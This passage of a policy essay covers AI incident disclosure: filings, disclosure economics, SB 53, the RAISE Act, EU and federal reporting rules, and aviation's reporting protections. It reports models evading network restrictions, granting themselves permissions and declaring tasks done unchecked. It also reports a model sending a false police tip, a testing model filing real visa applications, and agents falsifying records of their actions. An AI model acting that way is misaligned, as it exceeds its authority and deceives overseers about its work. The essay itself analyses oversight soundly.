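Other misbehaviour appears in more general terms. According to a passage reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, Anthropic's models and others in the industry had evaded network restrictions, given themselves permissions and declared tasks finished without checking. An investor could not tell from this how often Claude did these things, or whether it did them more than its rivals.

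Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length is a poor measure of candour, because a long list of possible disasters also protects the company from lawsuits if one of them happens. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI safety, argues that the filing plays down the danger and treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem.

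It is less surprising that Anthropic's S-1 includes the incidents given their financial consequences. The company suspended some evaluations and paused part of its training after the incidents, and it warns in the filing that pauses could delay revenue. This fits the pattern in the two larger studies, in which investors learn of an incident once it costs the company money.

### What readers should infer from silence

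In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why staying silent should not help a company. Suppose that companies have safety grades spread evenly from 1 to 5. Each knows its grade and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. If they all stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so companies graded 4 and 5 would publish. The average among the silent would then be 2, so companies graded 3 would publish. That would lower the average to 1.5, so companies graded 2 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would leave only the companies graded 1 silent, and readers would correctly assume that any silent company had the lowest grade.

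The argument fails if a company might have nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad news can then stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from companies that don't know their own news. Suppose the news about each company has a value between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. A share *q* of companies know their own value, and readers know *q* but not which companies are informed.

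An informed company publishes if its value is higher than what readers would infer from silence. The company at the threshold *t* is indifferent, so *t* must equal the average value of all silent companies. Silent companies consist of the uninformed, whose average is ½, and the informed with values below *t*, whose average is *t*/2:

t = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

The solution is

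t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

If half of the companies are informed, the threshold is 0.41. Out of 100 companies, 50 are silent because they know nothing and about 21 because their news is bad. The average value of these 71 is 0.41, so a company with a value of 0.40 gains by keeping quiet.

| Share of companies that are informed | Informed companies stay silent below | Companies hiding bad news, out of 100 | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
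|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

As companies learn more about themselves, news has to be worse to be worth hiding. But the number of companies hiding something rises at first, because more of them have something to hide, and falls substantially only when nearly all are informed.

OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare intrusion in July because it did not yet know about it. As long as a developer could plausibly be unaware of an incident, outsiders cannot infer much from a month without reports. If developers had to show that they monitored every training run, outsiders could infer much more from their silence, even without a duty to report any particular incident.

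In the model, readers draw the right conclusion from silence, but experiments suggest that many people do not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first player earned more when the guess was high.

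The first player always knew the number, and both players knew this, so the first player should have revealed it unless it was a 1. But players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who stayed silent expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average, so hiding a low number benefited them. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after every round.

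A laboratory game leaves out reporters, rivals and lawsuits, any of which might make real readers more suspicious. But readers of company announcements have a harder task than the game's guessers, because they do not know whether the company has anything to report and seldom find out afterwards. A company also has more reason to stay silent if reporting exposes it to lawsuits.

### Who must report what, and to whom

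In December 2025 several organisations, including the nonprofit Future Society, were calling for a national database of AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The United States had such databases for aircraft and medical devices but not for AI. California had just passed SB 53, a reporting law for the largest AI models, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027.

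SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

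The final text of the RAISE Act largely follows these definitions. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both sets use the term "serious incident", which covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

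The federal process dates from October 2026. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes how the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

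| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; police or another authority if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | State financial services department | $1 million, then $3 million |
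| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Set by each country |
| EU, most powerful models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US agencies' practices | Loss of control or a near miss | None that is binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |
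| SEC cyber rule | Material cyber incident | Four business days from judging it material | The public | SEC enforcement |

Only the SEC's rule makes the report itself public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary once a year. So few companies are large enough to be covered that the summary will have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which ones it describes. Allmendinger and colleagues note that serious-incident reports under the EU's high-risk rules go to authorities, not the public. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose extending the SEC's approach to AI incidents, though most incidents would still not have to be reported because they would not be material.

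Even confidential reports may make public statements more accurate. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that plaintiffs and regulators can compare what a company tells a state with what it tells investors. A developer that reports a serious failure to California will find it harder to tell shareholders that the same failure is a remote possibility.

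None of these deadlines starts when the incident happens. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If a 15-day rule like California's had covered the tip, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, despite reporting more than two months after the tip was sent. A rule that counts from discovery penalises slow reporting but not poor monitoring, and may reward companies that don't look for incidents.

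### An unauthorised action during training

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and Hoefer uses it to explain the new federal terms.

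SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt, and applying for a visa on the wrong website is neither deception of the developer nor a sign of catastrophe. The EU's high-risk rules apply only to systems on the market, and its rules for general-purpose models require a report only after serious harm.

The SEC's rule would not have applied either, even if Anthropic's shares had already been trading, because it covers only incidents that endanger a company's own systems or data. If a listed company's agent breaks into another firm, the victim may have to file a report, but this rule does not require one from the agent's owner.

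OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is a closer case because some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which might meet California's definition of deceiving the developer. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to pass a test and that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely. The wording allows that argument, and the company itself first decides whether its incident qualifies.

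The federal practices cover both 2026 episodes much more clearly than the state laws do. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes cases mainly caused by an attacker manipulating the model, and a company could still dispute whether an action was "significant". A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

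Those practices are voluntary, however. The laws with penalties cover rare disasters, and the definition that fits what agents have done carries no penalty. The official procedure was still being designed when the practices came out, although the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to disclose immediately sounds mandatory.

### Penalties and protection

A penalty affects a company's decision only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $200,000 in legal fees and lost business, a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Most bad incidents would probably cost much more than that to report.

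California's maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. At that rate, the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be almost $1 billion, about a thousand times California's. A fine of that size could make it worthwhile to report an incident even when it is very unlikely to be discovered otherwise, but it would also give companies' lawyers a strong reason to define each incident as narrowly as possible.

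Candid reporting can expose a company to legal costs. Hoefer points out that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Employees who expect their notes to be used against the company may write less down, which makes the internal record worse as well as the public one.

Aviation dealt with the problem by protecting people who report. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

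The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the mistake was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

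The system has since received more than two million reports. That total shows pilots trust it, but not how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers had to report their mistakes but would not be punished for them. According to a 2003 account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900 in the first year, while reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled. Flying over Denmark cannot have become dozens of times more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must have come from the kinds of mistakes that controllers had previously not reported. Because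 the law introduced the duty to report and the protection from punishment together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Aviation's protections for pilots who report errors are an imperfect model for AI developers. They protect individuals, who might lose their livelihood over one error, whereas a company that asks for the same protection may want to avoid paying for harm it could have prevented. NASA can easily disguise a report because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of laboratories develop AI, so a description of an unusual experiment might identify one of them. According to the AI Incident Database, AI failures also have less in common with each other than aircraft failures do, which makes it harder for one company to learn from another's mistakes.

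A reporting system can use both penalties and protection, as aviation does. Airlines must report accidents, and pilots can voluntarily report near misses with some protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and both regulatory and non-regulatory agencies. AI developers could be required to report any unauthorised action that reaches someone else's systems, even if it causes no injury, and could receive protection when they report near misses inside the laboratory.

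Employees should probably be protected first. SB 53 shields staff who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An internal channel is of limited use when senior managers already know about the problem, as they did at Cruise. With a confidential line to an outside body, any one of the many employees who knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian could have reported it.
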